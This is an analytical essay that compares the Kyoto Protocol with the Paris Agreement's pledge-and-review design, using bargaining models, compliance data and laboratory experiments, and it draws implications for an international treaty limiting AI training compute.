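Developing countries had a strong argument against equal treatment, which Di-Aping made at Copenhagen. If the atmosphere can safely hold only a limited amount of carbon dioxide, every tonne rich countries emit leaves less room for poor ones. In the talks on new Kyoto targets, the Third World Network, an advocacy group, argued that smaller cuts by rich countries would let them take more of the atmosphere and leave a greater burden on everyone else. Rich countries replied that no agreement could work if it left out most of the growth in emissions. Self-set pledges let governments sign an agreement without settling this dispute.

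This is a good explanation for why there was no formula in 1997 or 2015. Ringius and colleagues expected the hardest bargaining to be over specific rules rather than principles, and what happened to the Swiss list supports their view.

But disagreement about fairness didn't prevent binding targets in 1997. Negotiators put the indicators aside and bargained over the numbers directly. This must have become harder by 2009, most likely because of a change in which countries had to accept limits. At Kyoto the rich countries were dividing a burden among themselves, whereas at Copenhagen they were also asking countries with much lower incomes to act. The fairness explanation therefore depends heavily on the growth of the emerging economies.

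Principled objections are also hard to distinguish from self-interested ones. A government that wants no limit has a strong incentive to call the proposed one unfair. Still, the anger at Copenhagen was about procedure as well as shares, and small countries with hardly any emissions to protect also objected.

### The American effort to reopen the bargain

Allan attributes the shift to a long political contest over Kyoto, chiefly between the United States and the EU. The United States weakened the protocol by staying out, attacking it in public and setting up its own forums. One of these, the Asia-Pacific Partnership, began with six countries, including China and India, that produced about half of the world's emissions. In 2007 the Bush administration invited 17 countries and the EU to discuss a post-2012 framework that could include "nationally defined mid-term goals". American think tanks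 supplied much of the language. A 2004 Council on Foreign Relations publication contained one of the first contrasts between "top-down" and "bottom-up" climate treaties.

The EU defended Kyoto by investing in carbon markets and by steering discussions towards the technical details of carrying it out. In Allan's view, Copenhagen was a compromise in which the United States got an agreement it could call new, and the EU kept the UN process and the carbon markets it had built. Countries had already chosen their own targets under Kyoto, so the new language exaggerated the change.

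Unlike the others, this account explains why people described a familiar practice as an innovation. It also fits the timing, since the phrase "nationally defined" appeared in American proposals two years before Copenhagen. But the American forums achieved very little on their own. The 2007 process ended in a declaration, and Allan concedes that the United States had made no real gains from its forums by the time Obama took office. The idea of self-set pledges was also much older than Bush's campaign. Hungary and its partners had proposed a version in 1997, and on the eve of the Kyoto conference Russia suggested that industrialised countries add up their offers and call the sum the collective target.

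Allan may also understate how much changed. A target with a common base year, strict accounting and a penalty is quite different from one that a country can define and revise as it likes, even if the same officials choose both numbers. The emerging economies needed little American persuasion to prefer the more flexible kind.

The different parts of the shift probably had different causes. The growth of the emerging economies is the most convincing reason that the new agreement had to cover every country. Those economies refused binding limits, which also faced obstacles in the US Senate, so the targets could not be legally binding. Disagreement about fairness kept allocation formulas out, as it had at Kyoto. Letting countries choose their own targets was therefore a smaller change than the usual story suggests. The economist Bård Harstad explains the shift differently, with a bargaining model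 in which governments trade smaller commitments for wider participation.

### What each explanation would mean for AI

If the Senate was the main obstacle, supporters of an AI treaty should worry first about whether it is legally binding. A president could accept non-binding limits without the Senate, but the next president could drop them. Congress could also approve a binding agreement by simple majorities in both houses, as it does for trade deals. Either route would work with a formula, a common ceiling or pledges, so Kyoto's fate would give little reason to prefer one of these ways of setting limits over the others.

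If the main cause was growth outside Annex I, an AI treaty would need a rule for adding countries, and governments would have to agree on it before they knew whom it would affect. Suppose P, Q and R had exempted Q because it used only 20 per cent of the world's training compute. A few years later Q might use more than P and have a strong reason to keep its exemption. Limits could instead apply automatically to any country whose compute passes a set level. The delegates who rejected Estrada's attachment would probably have disliked this too, but negotiators could write the trigger into the AI treaty's original text, so that each country consents to it when it joins.

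A deadlock over fairness would be a reason not to divide a total among countries. A common ceiling and self-set pledges would both avoid that division, but pledges only postpone the dispute over fairness, so they may be a poor choice if the limit has to work within a few years.

The explanation based on American efforts to reopen the bargain is the most discouraging for AI. It suggests that a powerful country can wear down any design it dislikes by staying out and offering alternatives. Kyoto could begin without the United States because cuts in Europe and Japan still reduced emissions. A ceiling on dangerous training runs would achieve far less if the country with the leading developers stayed out. A low threshold for entry into force, like Estrada's 55 per cent, wouldn't solve this, so the other governments would have to get that country's agreement first, even though this would give it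 bargaining power.

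## Whether wide, weak agreements achieve more than narrow, strong ones

A treaty with weaker commitments will usually attract more members, but the larger membership may not make up for the weaker commitments. In *Pledge-and-Review Bargaining*, Harstad (2020) uses a mathematical model to work out when it does. He treats Kyoto and Paris as two procedures for bargaining over the same problem.

Harstad assumes that the members of a Kyoto-style treaty choose the cuts that are best for the group, because Kyoto's negotiators traded concessions. Each member therefore values a benefit to another member as much as a benefit to itself. Under pledge and review, no country makes its cut depend on anyone else's, so he assumes each gives other members' benefits a smaller weight, w, between 0 and 1.

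A country with a weight of 0 would pledge only what it was going to do anyway. Harstad (2018), in *Pledge-and-Review Bargaining*, an earlier paper with the same main title, explains why the weight might be higher. In his bargaining game, all countries announce pledges at once, and then each decides whether to accept the whole set. If any country refuses, they all wait and start again. If governments knew exactly how much delay the others would tolerate, each could trim its pledge slightly without provoking a refusal, and all would keep trimming until they pledged nothing extra. When they are unsure, a slightly larger pledge lowers the risk of refusal. Under fairly general assumptions about this uncertainty, the weight is below one half, and close to 0 when the uncertainty is small.

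The game fits the 2015 conference better than the pledge rounds since then, because governments in 2015 could still have refused to sign the treaty, and nobody votes on the later pledges. Other countries can still respond to a poor pledge by breaking their own, but that threat is vaguer, so w may well have fallen.

### A one-period illustration

*On International Cooperation* (Harstad, 2024) gives a simpler version of the model, with identical countries and a single period. The numbers below illustrate the model and are not estimates for any real treaty.

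Each unit of effort, such as a tonne of emissions avoided, is worth a to every country. An effort of q costs the country that makes it bq²/2, so each unit costs more than the one before. A country acting alone stops when the next unit would cost it more than a, which happens at q = a/b. In an agreement with m members, it also counts the benefit to the other m − 1 members at weight w, so it goes further:

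extra effort per member = w(m − 1)a/b

A member that leaves saves the cost of this extra effort. But each remaining member then has one country fewer to consider, and reduces its own effort by wa/b. Compared with having no agreement, the country's gains are:

gain if it stays = w(1 − w/2)(m − 1)² × a²/b

gain if it leaves = w(m − 1)(m − 2) × a²/b

A member does at least as well by staying as by leaving if the number of members, m, is no more than 1 + 2/w, where w is the weight. An agreement can therefore keep at most three members with a weight of 1, compared with 21 with a weight of 0.1.

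| Countries that matter | Weight w | Members | Extra effort per member | Total extra effort | Gain per member |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Many | 1 | 3 | 2a/b | 6a/b | 2a²/b |
| Many | 0.1 | 21 | 2a/b | 42a/b | 38a²/b |
| Two | 1 | 2 | a/b | 2a/b | 0.5a²/b |
| Two | 0.1 | 2 | 0.1a/b | 0.2a/b | 0.095a²/b |

When many countries matter, the wide, weak agreement produces seven times as much extra effort as the narrow, strong one. Its members care less about one another, but each has many more partners to consider, so each makes exactly as much extra effort as a member of the narrow agreement. This result depends on the assumption about costs. If costs rose more steeply, each member of the wide agreement would do less than each member of the narrow one, but members would still be better off in the wide one.

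If only two countries matter and both would take part anyway, weaker promises cannot attract anyone else, and the total achieved falls by nine-tenths. This case is the relevant one for AI because few countries train the leading models.

With an intermediate number of countries, the members may prefer an agreement that achieves less. Suppose six countries matter. Under the strong agreement, three join and add 6a/b of effort between them. Under the weak one, all six join but add only 3a/b. Each of the three original members still gains slightly more from the weak agreement (2.375a²/b instead of 2a²/b) because it does much less work. The other three are worse off than under the strong agreement, which would benefit them without their adding any effort. The weak agreement produces more total effort only if at least nine countries matter.

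### When members would choose pledges

Suppose M countries would join an agreement with a low weight w, and a smaller number m would join one with a higher weight W. The members of the strong agreement would rather have the weak one if

(M − 1)/(m − 1) > √[W(1 − W/2) / (w(1 − w/2))]

M cannot exceed the number of countries that matter to the problem. There is also a minimum for m, because some countries will take part whatever the procedure. EU members, for example, cannot easily leave an environmental treaty on their own. Pledge and review therefore becomes more attractive as more countries matter and fewer are certain to take part.

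Harstad argues that both changes happened between the 1990s and the 2010s. Emerging economies grew, and seven of the countries on the Annex I list stayed out of Kyoto's second period. To put numbers on the condition, he gives Kyoto a weight of 1 and Paris a weight of 1/97, the value at which the model predicts about 195 members. This makes the right-hand side about 7. With 37 committed countries, the left-hand side is 194/36, or 5.4, so the committed countries prefer Kyoto. With 28, it is 194/27, or 7.2, so they prefer Paris. The European Union had 28 members at the time, which he describes as a coincidence.

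The model also fits other differences between the treaties and one similarity, their five-year commitment periods. In the full version, countries invest in clean energy over many years. Long periods let targets fall out of date as this investment builds up. Short periods discourage investment, because a country with plenty of clean energy can expect the others to demand deeper cuts from it in the next talks. Economists call this the hold-up problem. The length that best balances these two problems does not depend on w, so both treaties should have periods of the same length.

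The fit is impressive for one model, but Harstad built the model to explain facts he already knew, and he chose the Paris weight to produce the right number of members. His condition also concerns what members prefer, which can differ from what an agreement achieves. The next table applies the one-period formulas to his numbers, with effort in units of a/b and gains in units of a²/b.

| Agreement | Members | Extra effort per member | Total extra effort | Gain per member |
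|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak (w = 1/97) | 195 | 2 | 390 | 386 |
| Strong (w = 1) | 3 | 2 | 6 | 2 |
| Strong (w = 1) | 20 | 19 | 380 | 180.5 |
| Strong (w = 1) | 28 | 27 | 756 | 364.5 |
| Strong (w = 1) | 37 | 36 | 1,332 | 648 |

With 28 committed countries, the members do slightly better under pledges, but the strong agreement would produce almost twice as much effort. Pledges produce more effort only if the strong agreement has 20 members or fewer. The full model gives the same result because its formulas have the same form.

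Harstad finds that the committed countries want to switch to pledges too early for the good of the world as a whole, and the others too late. This matches the wish of many developing countries to keep Kyoto, which let them benefit from other countries' cuts without limits of their own.

Asking for less stops helping once all 195 countries have joined, because lowering the weight further attracts no new members. At a weight of 1/1000, their total extra effort would be about 38, which is less than what seven countries would produce under a strong agreement. A wide agreement therefore needs pledges that go at least somewhat beyond what governments had already planned, and critics of self-set pledges doubt that these pledges do.

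### Could a strong agreement keep 37 members?

Harstad's model predicts only three members for a strong agreement, so he has to assume that the rest of Kyoto's 37 were committed for other reasons. Eichner and Schopf (2020), in *Pledge and Review Bargaining in Environmental Agreements*, think this assumption is unreasonable and try to do without it. In their model, the cost of new clean energy capacity depends not only on how much a country adds, as in Harstad's, but also on how much it already has.

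With this change, leaving a strong agreement can become much less attractive. When a country leaves, the remaining members may sign an agreement for only one period, hoping that the country will come back. Because of the hold-up problem, members invest no more in clean energy during the last period of an agreement than they would without one. The only period of a one-period agreement is also its last, so investment drops and later emissions rise. This harms every country, including the one that left. A country that expects this response may decide to stay, so the agreement can keep far more than three members.

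The remaining members will respond this way only if getting the country back is worth a period of low investment. Members of a very large agreement would lose little from one country's absence and would sign a lasting deal without it. Eichner and Schopf therefore look for cases in which exactly 37 countries would stay in a strong agreement and 195 in a weak one. In these cases, the strong agreement is better for its members whenever the weak agreement's weight is below 0.0174. Harstad's value, 1/97 or about 0.0103, is well below this.

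At the threshold, each of the 37 countries cuts its energy use 37 times as much as it would without a treaty, and each of the 195 cuts its use 4.4 times as much. Together, the 37 countries add about twice as much effort as the 195. A later version, *Pledge and Review Bargaining in Environmental Agreements* (Eichner and Schopf, 2021), describes Kyoto as "Pareto superior" in many cases, meaning it makes some countries better off and none worse off.

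The two models differ less than their conclusions suggest. Harstad also finds that 37 committed countries would prefer Kyoto. The models differ on whether so many countries would stay in a demanding treaty, and here the record favours Harstad, since Canada left and several others refused new targets. The remaining members made the second period longer than the first, eight years instead of five, so that it would last until the Paris pledges took effect. That was a special circumstance, but the longer period gives no support to the idea that fear of a short agreement held Kyoto together. A strong agreement might still have lasted if it had included the United States and China, since other countries gave their absence as one reason for leaving.

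Other models add to the disagreement. *A dynamic analysis of international environmental agreements under partial cooperation* (Colombo, Labrecciosa and Van Long, 2022) finds that wide, shallow agreements don't last as long as narrow, deep ones but leave everyone better off. *Strategic Delegation in the Formation of Modest International Environmental Agreements* (Spycher and Winkler) examines countries that appoint someone to set their emissions. If a country joins before making the appointment, it can choose a person who cares less about the climate than it does, which cancels the whole gain in membership from asking members for smaller emissions cuts. The problem disappears if the person appointed also decides whether to join.

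The models of Harstad and of Eichner and Schopf treat countries as nearly identical, which makes the number of members look more important than it is. Adding a hundred small emitters to a climate treaty may matter less than losing a large one. Harstad notes that when countries differ, a better treaty may require more of some members than of others, so governments need not choose between a single demanding standard and a single lenient one.

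### Kyoto's members met their targets, but some countries had left

Harstad expects strong promises to need more enforcement. If countries repeat the one-period agreement over time and cooperation ends for good as soon as one of them cheats, a member will keep its promise as long as it values the next period at least w/2 times as much as the present one. A weight w of 0.1 requires it to value the next period at only 5 per cent of the present one, while a weight of 1 requires 50 per cent. The model therefore offers a reason for making Kyoto's targets legally binding, which Paris may not have needed to do.

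All 36 countries that fully participated in the Kyoto Protocol met their legal targets for 2008 to 2012, according to the analysis of final data in *Compliance of the Parties to the Kyoto Protocol* (Shishlov, Morel and Bellassen, 2016). Nine of them emitted more than their targets allowed and made up the difference with allowances or credits from elsewhere.

This perfect score leaves out the United States, which never joined, and Canada, which withdrew when it was on course to miss its target. Counting only the countries that stay in a treaty makes it look more successful. Some of the targets were also easy to meet. Russia and Ukraine had promised only to keep emissions at 1990 levels, and their heavy industry had collapsed since then, so they had large surpluses of allowances without having made any effort to cut emissions. A country that bought these allowances could meet its target without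 causing any reduction.

To find out what the treaty changed, researchers have to estimate what its members would have emitted without it. *Collective Reciprocity and the Failure of Climate Change Mitigation Treaties*, a conference draft, uses generalised synthetic control, which bases this estimate on countries without targets and on how emissions moved before the treaty. The draft concludes that climate treaties have not reduced their members' emissions. Nada Maamoun used the same method in *The Kyoto protocol: Empirical evidence of a hidden success* (2019) but found a reduction of about 7 per cent.

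Results like these depend heavily on the comparison countries. Most countries without Kyoto targets were poorer and growing faster than those with them, and few had experienced anything like the collapse of the Soviet economy. The 2008 financial crisis also came just as the first commitment period began, and it reduced emissions most in some of the countries that had targets. The size of Kyoto's effect is therefore uncertain, and it may have been small.

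Kyoto may have been narrow without being especially deep. A small effect would also cast doubt on giving it a weight of 1, as does the fact that governments submitted their own numbers. If the true weight was 0.2, the one-period formulas imply that Kyoto's 37 members added 266 units of effort, less than the 390 from 195 countries at Harstad's Paris weight. Kyoto would need a weight above about 0.3 to produce more than Paris.

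### Paris pledges offer at most a third of the cut needed by 2035

The Paris Agreement, which has no binding targets, is usually judged by whether countries' pledges add up to enough. The UN Environment Programme (UNEP) estimates this every year in its *Emissions Gap Report*. The October 2026 edition finds that if countries fully carried out their pledges, global emissions in 2035 would be 11 to 15 per cent below their 2025 level, according to Carbon Brief's *UNEP* (2026). Emissions would need to fall by 45 per cent to follow the path UNEP now considers the best still available, on which warming peaks at 1.7 to 1.8 °C and returns to about 1.5 °C by 2100. For 2030, the pledges amount to a cut of 5 to 8 per cent, compared with the 18 per cent needed for that path.

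Al-Monitor's *World falling 'dangerously short' on climate action* (2026) reports that the pledges put the world on course for 2.6 °C of warming this century. Under current policies the figure is 2.8 °C. Governments have promised somewhat more than they are doing, but even if they kept every promise, they would miss the treaty's goal by a wide margin. Each five-year round of pledges that passes with emissions at today's level adds about 0.1 °C to peak warming, according to Eco-Business' *Countries' climate plans point to 2.6°C*.

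Successive pledge rounds were supposed to close the gap, but the latest one was slow. Countries had until February 2025 to submit pledges for 2035, as Carbon Brief noted in its coverage of the previous UNEP report. By 9 November 2025, 113 parties, accounting for about 69 per cent of 2019 emissions, had submitted new pledges, according to Mongabay India's *As global emissions start to drop* (2025). *The new NDCs for 2035*, by the Dutch environmental research agency PBL, counts only pledges with an emissions target for 2035. It found 104 by the end of March 2026, out of 180 parties with a pledge in force. Nearly every country is a member of the Paris Agreement, but far fewer take part in each round on time.

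PBL also found that the new pledges left a larger gap in 2035 than the old ones had left in 2030. Emissions have to fall faster with each round to stay on track for the goal, so a country can strengthen its pledge, as the treaty expects, and still fall further behind.

UNEP's headline figures don't clearly show whether the pledges are improving. UNEP's *Emissions Gap Report 2025, Key Messages* (2025) put warming under full implementation at 2.3 to 2.5 °C, lower than the year before, but attributed part of the drop to changes in method. A year later the estimate had risen to 2.6 °C, even though more countries had submitted pledges. The American withdrawal may explain some of the rise, since UNEP had expected it to add about 0.1 °C.

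UNEP also changed its benchmark in 2026 because it had concluded that the world could no longer avoid warming well past 1.5 °C. The gap in 2035 is 16 billion tonnes against the new path, assuming that countries also carry out the parts of their pledges that depend on outside help. It would have been 25 billion against the path UNEP used a year earlier, according to the UNEP text reproduced in Desdemona Despair's *UN Emissions Gap Report* (2026). Anyone who compared the published gaps without noticing the change would see progress that hadn't happened. The world emitted 58.4 billion tonnes in 2025.

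Paris survived two American withdrawals, as the model would predict for a weak agreement. At a weight of 1/97, the loss of one member out of 195 would reduce each remaining country's extra effort by only half a per cent. In a strong agreement with 37 members, losing one would reduce it by almost 3 per cent. But if other countries barely respond when a member leaves, the member has little to lose by leaving, apart from its reputation. And the United States is the second-largest emitter, so its departure matters far more than the loss of an average member.

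### Why the record can't show which design works better

The most encouraging figure for Paris is the slower growth of global emissions, which averaged 1.7 per cent a year from 1990 to 2015 and 0.8 per cent a year since 2016, Carbon Brief reports. But the change of treaty may not be the main reason. Over the same years, solar and wind power grew faster than even the most optimistic forecasts. Germany, China and others had been subsidising solar panels since long before Paris, and panels would probably have kept getting cheaper under a Kyoto-style treaty too. Cheaper clean energy also makes it less costly to promise cuts, so some pledges may reflect the fall in prices more than the treaty.

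The influence can also run the other way. Governments that expect a long series of stronger pledges may build more wind farms, and companies may invest more in making solar panels. UNEP sees evidence that climate policies reduce emissions, but governments adopt them for many reasons, including air pollution and the price of imported fuel, so it is very hard to say how much of the slower growth in emissions would have happened without Paris.

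Kyoto left most countries without targets, so researchers can compare them, though imperfectly, with the countries that had targets. Almost every country joined Paris, so there is no comparable group outside it. The United States has left twice, but both times under a president opposed to climate policy, who would probably have changed the country's policies even if it had stayed.

Kyoto and Paris are also usually judged by different standards. People who call Kyoto a success often point out that its members met their own targets, while people who call Paris a failure compare its pledges with a temperature goal. Kyoto would do badly against a temperature goal too, because its targets covered a minority of the world's emissions, and global emissions were higher at the end of its first period than at the start, despite a dip in 2009 during the financial crisis. It is hard to score Paris on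 whether members meet their own targets, because many pledges are for 2030 or 2035 and some depend on foreign money.

Harstad remarks that two global climate agreements are too few data points to learn much from, and cites this as a reason to rely on theory. But the theories' conclusions reverse when one assumption about the cost of clean energy changes. New treaties would add evidence only slowly, since the world negotiates a major climate treaty about once every twenty years. Laboratory experiments can place similar groups under different rules and compare what they contribute, though with much smaller stakes.

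## Whether review or a common rule makes parties contribute more

In a laboratory, researchers can run the same negotiation dozens of times and change one rule between runs. Most experiments on climate treaties are public goods games. Each player starts with some money and may put part of it into a common project that benefits everyone. Contributors get back less than they put in, but the group gets back more. A selfish player therefore gives nothing, and a group of selfish players ends up poorer than one where everyone gives.

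In these games, review has usually raised promises more than contributions. A common rule has raised contributions more than review has, though it was tested without some of the obstacles it would face in practice.

### Grading other players' pledges

In *An Experimental Investigation into 'Pledge and Review' in Climate Negotiations*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2016) built a game around the main features of the Paris Agreement. They split 195 students in Magdeburg, Germany, into groups of five. Each player had 5 black chips worth 10 cents each, which stood for cheap emissions cuts, and 15 red chips worth one euro each, which stood for expensive cuts. Every chip a player contributed paid 5 cents to each member of the group.

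The game also had a catastrophe that cost every player 20 euros. It was certain if the group contributed 50 or fewer of its 100 chips. Each chip above 50 lowered the probability by two percentage points, so contributing all 100 removed the danger. Above 50 chips, a red chip was worth 45 cents to the player who gave it (5 cents plus 2 per cent of 20 euros) and 2.25 euros to the group. Counting 19 euros that could not be contributed, each player would leave with 24 euros if everyone gave everything and 14.50 if everyone gave nothing.

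Each group first set a target, the median of its members' proposals. The players then pledged amounts and contributed in two stages, so they could see what the others had given before deciding how much to add. Targets and pledges were not binding. In three of the four versions, the players also graded one another from 1 to 6, as German schools do. They did this after the pledges, between the two contribution stages, or at the end. The grades did not affect anyone's earnings.

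Pledges were higher in all three versions with grades, but contributions rose much less. Grading at the end had the best result, with contributions 19 per cent higher than without grades and the average chance of catastrophe down from 84 to 62 per cent. This difference is on the border of statistical significance. If grading had no effect, chance would produce a gap this large about one time in nine. But with only about ten groups in each version, the experiment could easily have missed a real effect of moderate size. The two earlier kinds of grading made no detectable difference to contributions.

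Grading, where it helped, raised contributions indirectly. Players who knew that grades were coming proposed higher targets, which led to higher pledges. Players who saw high pledges then expected more from the others and gave more themselves. The effect weakened along the way, since a player who pledged one more chip contributed only about a third of a chip more, other things being equal.

The timing also changed what earned a good grade. Players who graded straight after the pledges gave good marks for large promises, since they had nothing else to judge. Players who graded at the end marked down people who had promised a lot and given little. They graded themselves more leniently, at 2.4 on average, compared with 3.6 from the rest of the group.

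Grades did little to stop free riding. Eleven of the 39 groups contributed at least 75 chips, and only one of these had a member who gave five chips or fewer in the first stage. The six groups that made catastrophe certain had an average of 1.7 such members. The other members of these groups saw the low contributions and held back in the second stage.

### When a partner can reject the pledges

Lippert and Tremewan (2021), in *Pledge-and-review in the laboratory*, found that pledge and review raised players' earnings in every setting tested. The 310 participants in Auckland played 20 rounds in pairs, with a new partner each time. Each had 12 units of money, and each unit contributed paid 0.75 to both players. The players each pledged an amount, then voted on the two pledges as a package. If both accepted, the pledges became binding; otherwise, neither contributed and each received a fallback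 payment.

This is a simplified version of Harstad's bargaining game, in which countries pledge more than the minimum only if they are unsure how much delay the others will tolerate. To test that prediction, the researchers varied the fallback. In one version it was 12 units for everyone. In the others it was set randomly at 6 or 18, and players learned the amounts either before or after pledging.

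Without pledges or voting, players contributed 2.6 units on average. With the fixed fallback they contributed 5.5. With random fallbacks they contributed 3.5 if they knew the amounts in advance and 3.3 if they didn't, and neither figure is clearly higher than 2.6. Yet average earnings were about 10 per cent higher in all three versions than without pledges or voting.

The random fallbacks explain much of the gain in those two versions. If no one pledged anything, two players who both had a fallback of 18 would refuse the deal and take 18 each. All other pairs would average 12 per player, so the overall average would be 13.5. Players in the game without review earned about 13.3, even though they contributed. Only the version with the fixed fallback is good evidence that this kind of review makes people contribute more.

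It worked there because many people are willing to contribute if others do. In an ordinary public goods game they meet partners who give little, become discouraged and give less each round. With a veto, they can offer a lot at no risk, because they can reject a partner who offers too little. The generous player also loses little by rejecting. If one player pledges 12 and the other 6, the first loses 1.5 units from a rejection and the second loses 7.5. Contributions in this version held up for all 20 rounds.

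The results contradict Harstad's prediction about uncertainty. In theory, players who didn't know the fallbacks should have pledged all 12 units, and players with the fixed fallback no more than 2. They pledged 6.2 and 7.6 respectively. Lippert and Tremewan suspect that kindness weakened the threat of refusal. Players who turned out to have a fallback of 18 often accepted a worse deal to spare a partner who had only 6, which reduced the need for large pledges.

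### Players who kept pledges that changed nothing

Del Ponte, Masiliūnas and Lim (2025), in *Decentralized voluntary agreements do not reduce emissions in a climate change experiment*, tested whether penalties would make pledges work better. The 371 participants, in Singapore, played online in groups of three. Each chose how much to produce, from 0 to 40 units, and earned 12 points per unit unless a disaster wiped out the round's earnings. To get the probability of disaster, the group's total production was divided by 100 and the result squared, so a total of 60 units meant a 36 per cent risk for each player. The group did best if each member produced 19.2 units, but selfish players would produce 25.8.

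After three rounds without an agreement, most groups could make one. Players pledged not to exceed a limit they chose themselves, the group put the pledges to a majority vote, and each player decided whether to join. Some groups also had a fine of 8 points for each unit over the pledge. In some groups, players awarded one another reputation points, and the researchers had a tree planted in the winner's name. The experiment combined these features in six versions, including one with no agreement or ratings.

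Average production was between 23.2 and 24 units in all six. Most players joined the agreements, and they kept their pledges at least 90 per cent of the time. But the average pledge was above 25 units, more than players actually produced. Even in the most ambitious version, only a third of the pledges were below what the player had been producing before. The experiment reproduced the problem behind the main objection to self-set pledges, in a setting where the researchers could see what each player did without an agreement.

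The fines raised compliance from 90 to 98 per cent but had no effect on production. Players could avoid them by pledging high or staying out. No climate treaty has combined self-set targets with automatic fines, so the result is useful evidence on a design that governments might otherwise find attractive. It suggests that making a pledge binding achieves little if the country still sets its own target.

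Ratings did no better. Heavy producers received fewer reputation points but did not produce less as a result. In earlier games that Del Ponte and colleagues reviewed, other players' approval or disapproval led to at most a mild improvement, which faded over time.

| | Barrett and Dannenberg | Lippert and Tremewan | Del Ponte and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Players in a group | 5 | 2 | 3 |
| Rounds | 1, after practice | 20, with changing partners | 18, with the same group |
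| Are pledges binding? | No | Yes, once both accept | No, or backed by a fine |
| Form of review | Grades | Veto | Majority vote, with ratings in some versions |
| Catastrophe | Certain up to a threshold, then less likely | None | Risk rises smoothly with production |
| Effect on contributions or cuts | Up to 19 per cent more, but uncertain | Doubled in one version, unclear in two | None |

The games differ in many ways, so no one can be sure which difference matters most, but the veto is the most likely explanation for Lippert and Tremewan's better result. It let players withhold their own contribution from a partner who offered too little, whereas a bad grade takes no money from a free rider.

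Review under the Paris Agreement is closer to grading than to a veto, since no country can veto another's new pledge. The veto game, like Harstad's model, fits the 2015 conference better than it fits this review. It would also fit an AI treaty in which each country announced its limit before any of them ratified. Even then, a veto works best between two parties. In a large group, one refusal either blocks everyone or leaves the rest to go ahead without the country that refused.

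### A uniform minimum for four unequal players

Schmidt and Ockenfels ran the most direct comparison between separate pledges and a common rule, with 500 participants in Munich. Groups of four negotiated how much to contribute to a joint project. In the main experiment, the players had different amounts of money and gained different amounts from the project.

Some groups used individual commitments, in which each player decided only their own contribution. Others had to agree unanimously on a tailored package that listed a contribution for every participant. The rest used the uniform minimum described earlier, in which the lowest proposal binds all participants. The table shows average contributions as a percentage of the amount that would have been best for the group.

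| Design | Unequal players, binding | Unequal players, not binding | Equal players, binding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual commitments | 45% | 34% | 41% |
| Tailored package | 48% | 34% | 58% |
| Uniform minimum | 83% | 52% | 57% |

For unequal players, the uniform minimum did best whether or not commitments were binding, and it did better without enforcement than the other two designs did with it. Players could gain by staying out and letting the others contribute, but 82 per cent took part, almost the same as with individual commitments. Enforcement helped the uniform minimum most, adding 31 percentage points to contributions, compared with 11 for individual commitments.

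The tailored package, by contrast, failed because only 43 per cent of the negotiations ended in agreement. Agreement was difficult because there were many possible packages and each player preferred one that required more from the others. When players did agree, the package committed them to 87 per cent of the best amount, nearly as good as the uniform minimum.

This design, which Schmidt and Ockenfels present as a model of Kyoto, doesn't test allocation formulas. Like Kyoto's negotiators, the players had no rule for deriving the contributions. When the players were equal, an equal split was the obvious package, and the tailored design did as well as the uniform one. A formula might help unequal players in the same way, if they could agree on it. Schmidt and Ockenfels suggest that a proportional rule, such as contributions to a climate fund in proportion to GDP, may suit some problems better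 than an identical amount, but they left that for later studies.

The size of the advantage also depends on the details of the game. With equal players, the uniform minimum produced only 57 per cent of the best amount instead of 83, and somewhat fewer people took part. A rule that follows the lowest proposal is also risky in a large group. Schmidt and Ockenfels expect that some of the 192 countries will always want to do almost nothing, so they favour starting with a club of major economies and using trade measures and payments to bring in the rest.

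### Ten countries and one carbon price

Schmidt also helped run a more realistic test with student clubs that simulate UN conferences, reported in *A Model United Nations Experiment on Climate Negotiations* (Hofmann, Kyriacou and Schmidt, 2022). At each of six one-day conferences in Germany and Switzerland, the experiment randomly divided 20 delegates between two committees. Each committee had the same ten members, including the United States, China, India, Russia and the European Union. The delegates had prepared for almost eight hours on average and written papers on their country's position.

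One committee agreed on a non-binding goal for world emissions, and then each country set its own binding cuts for 2030, 2040 and 2050. The other negotiated a uniform carbon price for the same years. The organisers told everyone to assume that a price of 60 dollars would hold emissions steady and that each further 60 dollars would cut them by 40 percentage points. They also assumed that emissions would rise by 40 per cent in any country that rejected its committee's resolution.

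Averaged over the three dates, emissions fell by about 20 per cent under the common price and 5 per cent under separate commitments. With only six conferences, the overall difference isn't statistically significant, though the difference for 2050 is. For 2030, both committees accepted a rise of about 8 per cent. The common price therefore did better mainly in delegates' promises for the distant future, which are also the promises real governments find easiest to make.

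To the researchers' surprise, 93 per cent of countries supported the common price and only 80 per cent supported the resolutions with separate commitments. The American delegates rejected five of the six resolutions with separate commitments, even though they could have accepted them and pledged almost nothing. The common price gave Russia and Saudi Arabia a reason to bargain because, as fuel exporters, they feared a high price in other countries. They offered their votes in return for a lower price, which brought more countries into the agreement but made it weaker.

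The price also came with a border tax, a charge on imports meant to stop production from moving to countries without the price. That gave countries another reason to join, so the higher participation may not be due to the common rule alone.

Under the common price, the unequal parties' average cuts ranged from 12 to 22 per cent. With separate commitments, their averages ranged from a cut of almost 55 per cent to an increase of 33 per cent. The European Union, Japan, Canada and Australia cut more when they set their own numbers, while China, Russia, Saudi Arabia and the United States cut more under the common price. The EU and Japan offered to go beyond the common price, but the rules did not count anything extra.

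India and South Africa did about the same under both. Their delegates sometimes objected to paying the same price as rich countries, then accepted because climate change would hurt them most and because they hoped for money from a fund. The organisers had told both committees to leave compensation to a later conference, so the poorer countries' support depended partly on payments that no one had yet agreed to make. Hofmann and colleagues say that researchers still need to study how countries could negotiate these payments.

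### Dividing a fixed total between rich and poor

Gosnell and Tavoni (2017), in *A bargaining experiment on heterogeneity and side deals in climate negotiations*, studied a game closer to dividing an emissions budget. Groups of six had 100 pounds between them, which stood for both their wealth and their emissions. In most versions, two rich players had 30 pounds each and four poor players had 10 each. Each player stated what share of their own money they wanted to keep. If the demands totalled 60 pounds or less, the players received what they asked for. If not, they tried again, and the limit fell by 10 pounds every two rounds. After eight failures, they kept only a tenth of their money.

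All the groups with equal players agreed within four rounds, compared with 79 per cent of the unequal groups that had no side deals. With so few groups, this difference is suggestive at best. Side deals, in which the rich or the poor players first agreed on a ceiling for their own demands, did not clearly change the success rate.

Restraint by rich players mattered much more than restraint by poor ones. Groups that agreed within two rounds had an average of 1.7 rich players who began by asking to keep no more than 60 per cent, compared with 0.9 in the other groups. The number of restrained poor players hardly differed. Arithmetic explains some of this, since a rich player who gives up one percentage point frees three times as much money as a poor player who does the same.

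However, poor players raised their demands by almost four percentage points for each rich player who had kept to the limit in the previous round, and rich players responded similarly to restraint by poor players. This is the opposite of the "soft reciprocity" that Falkner hopes for under the Paris Agreement.

### How far students can stand in for governments

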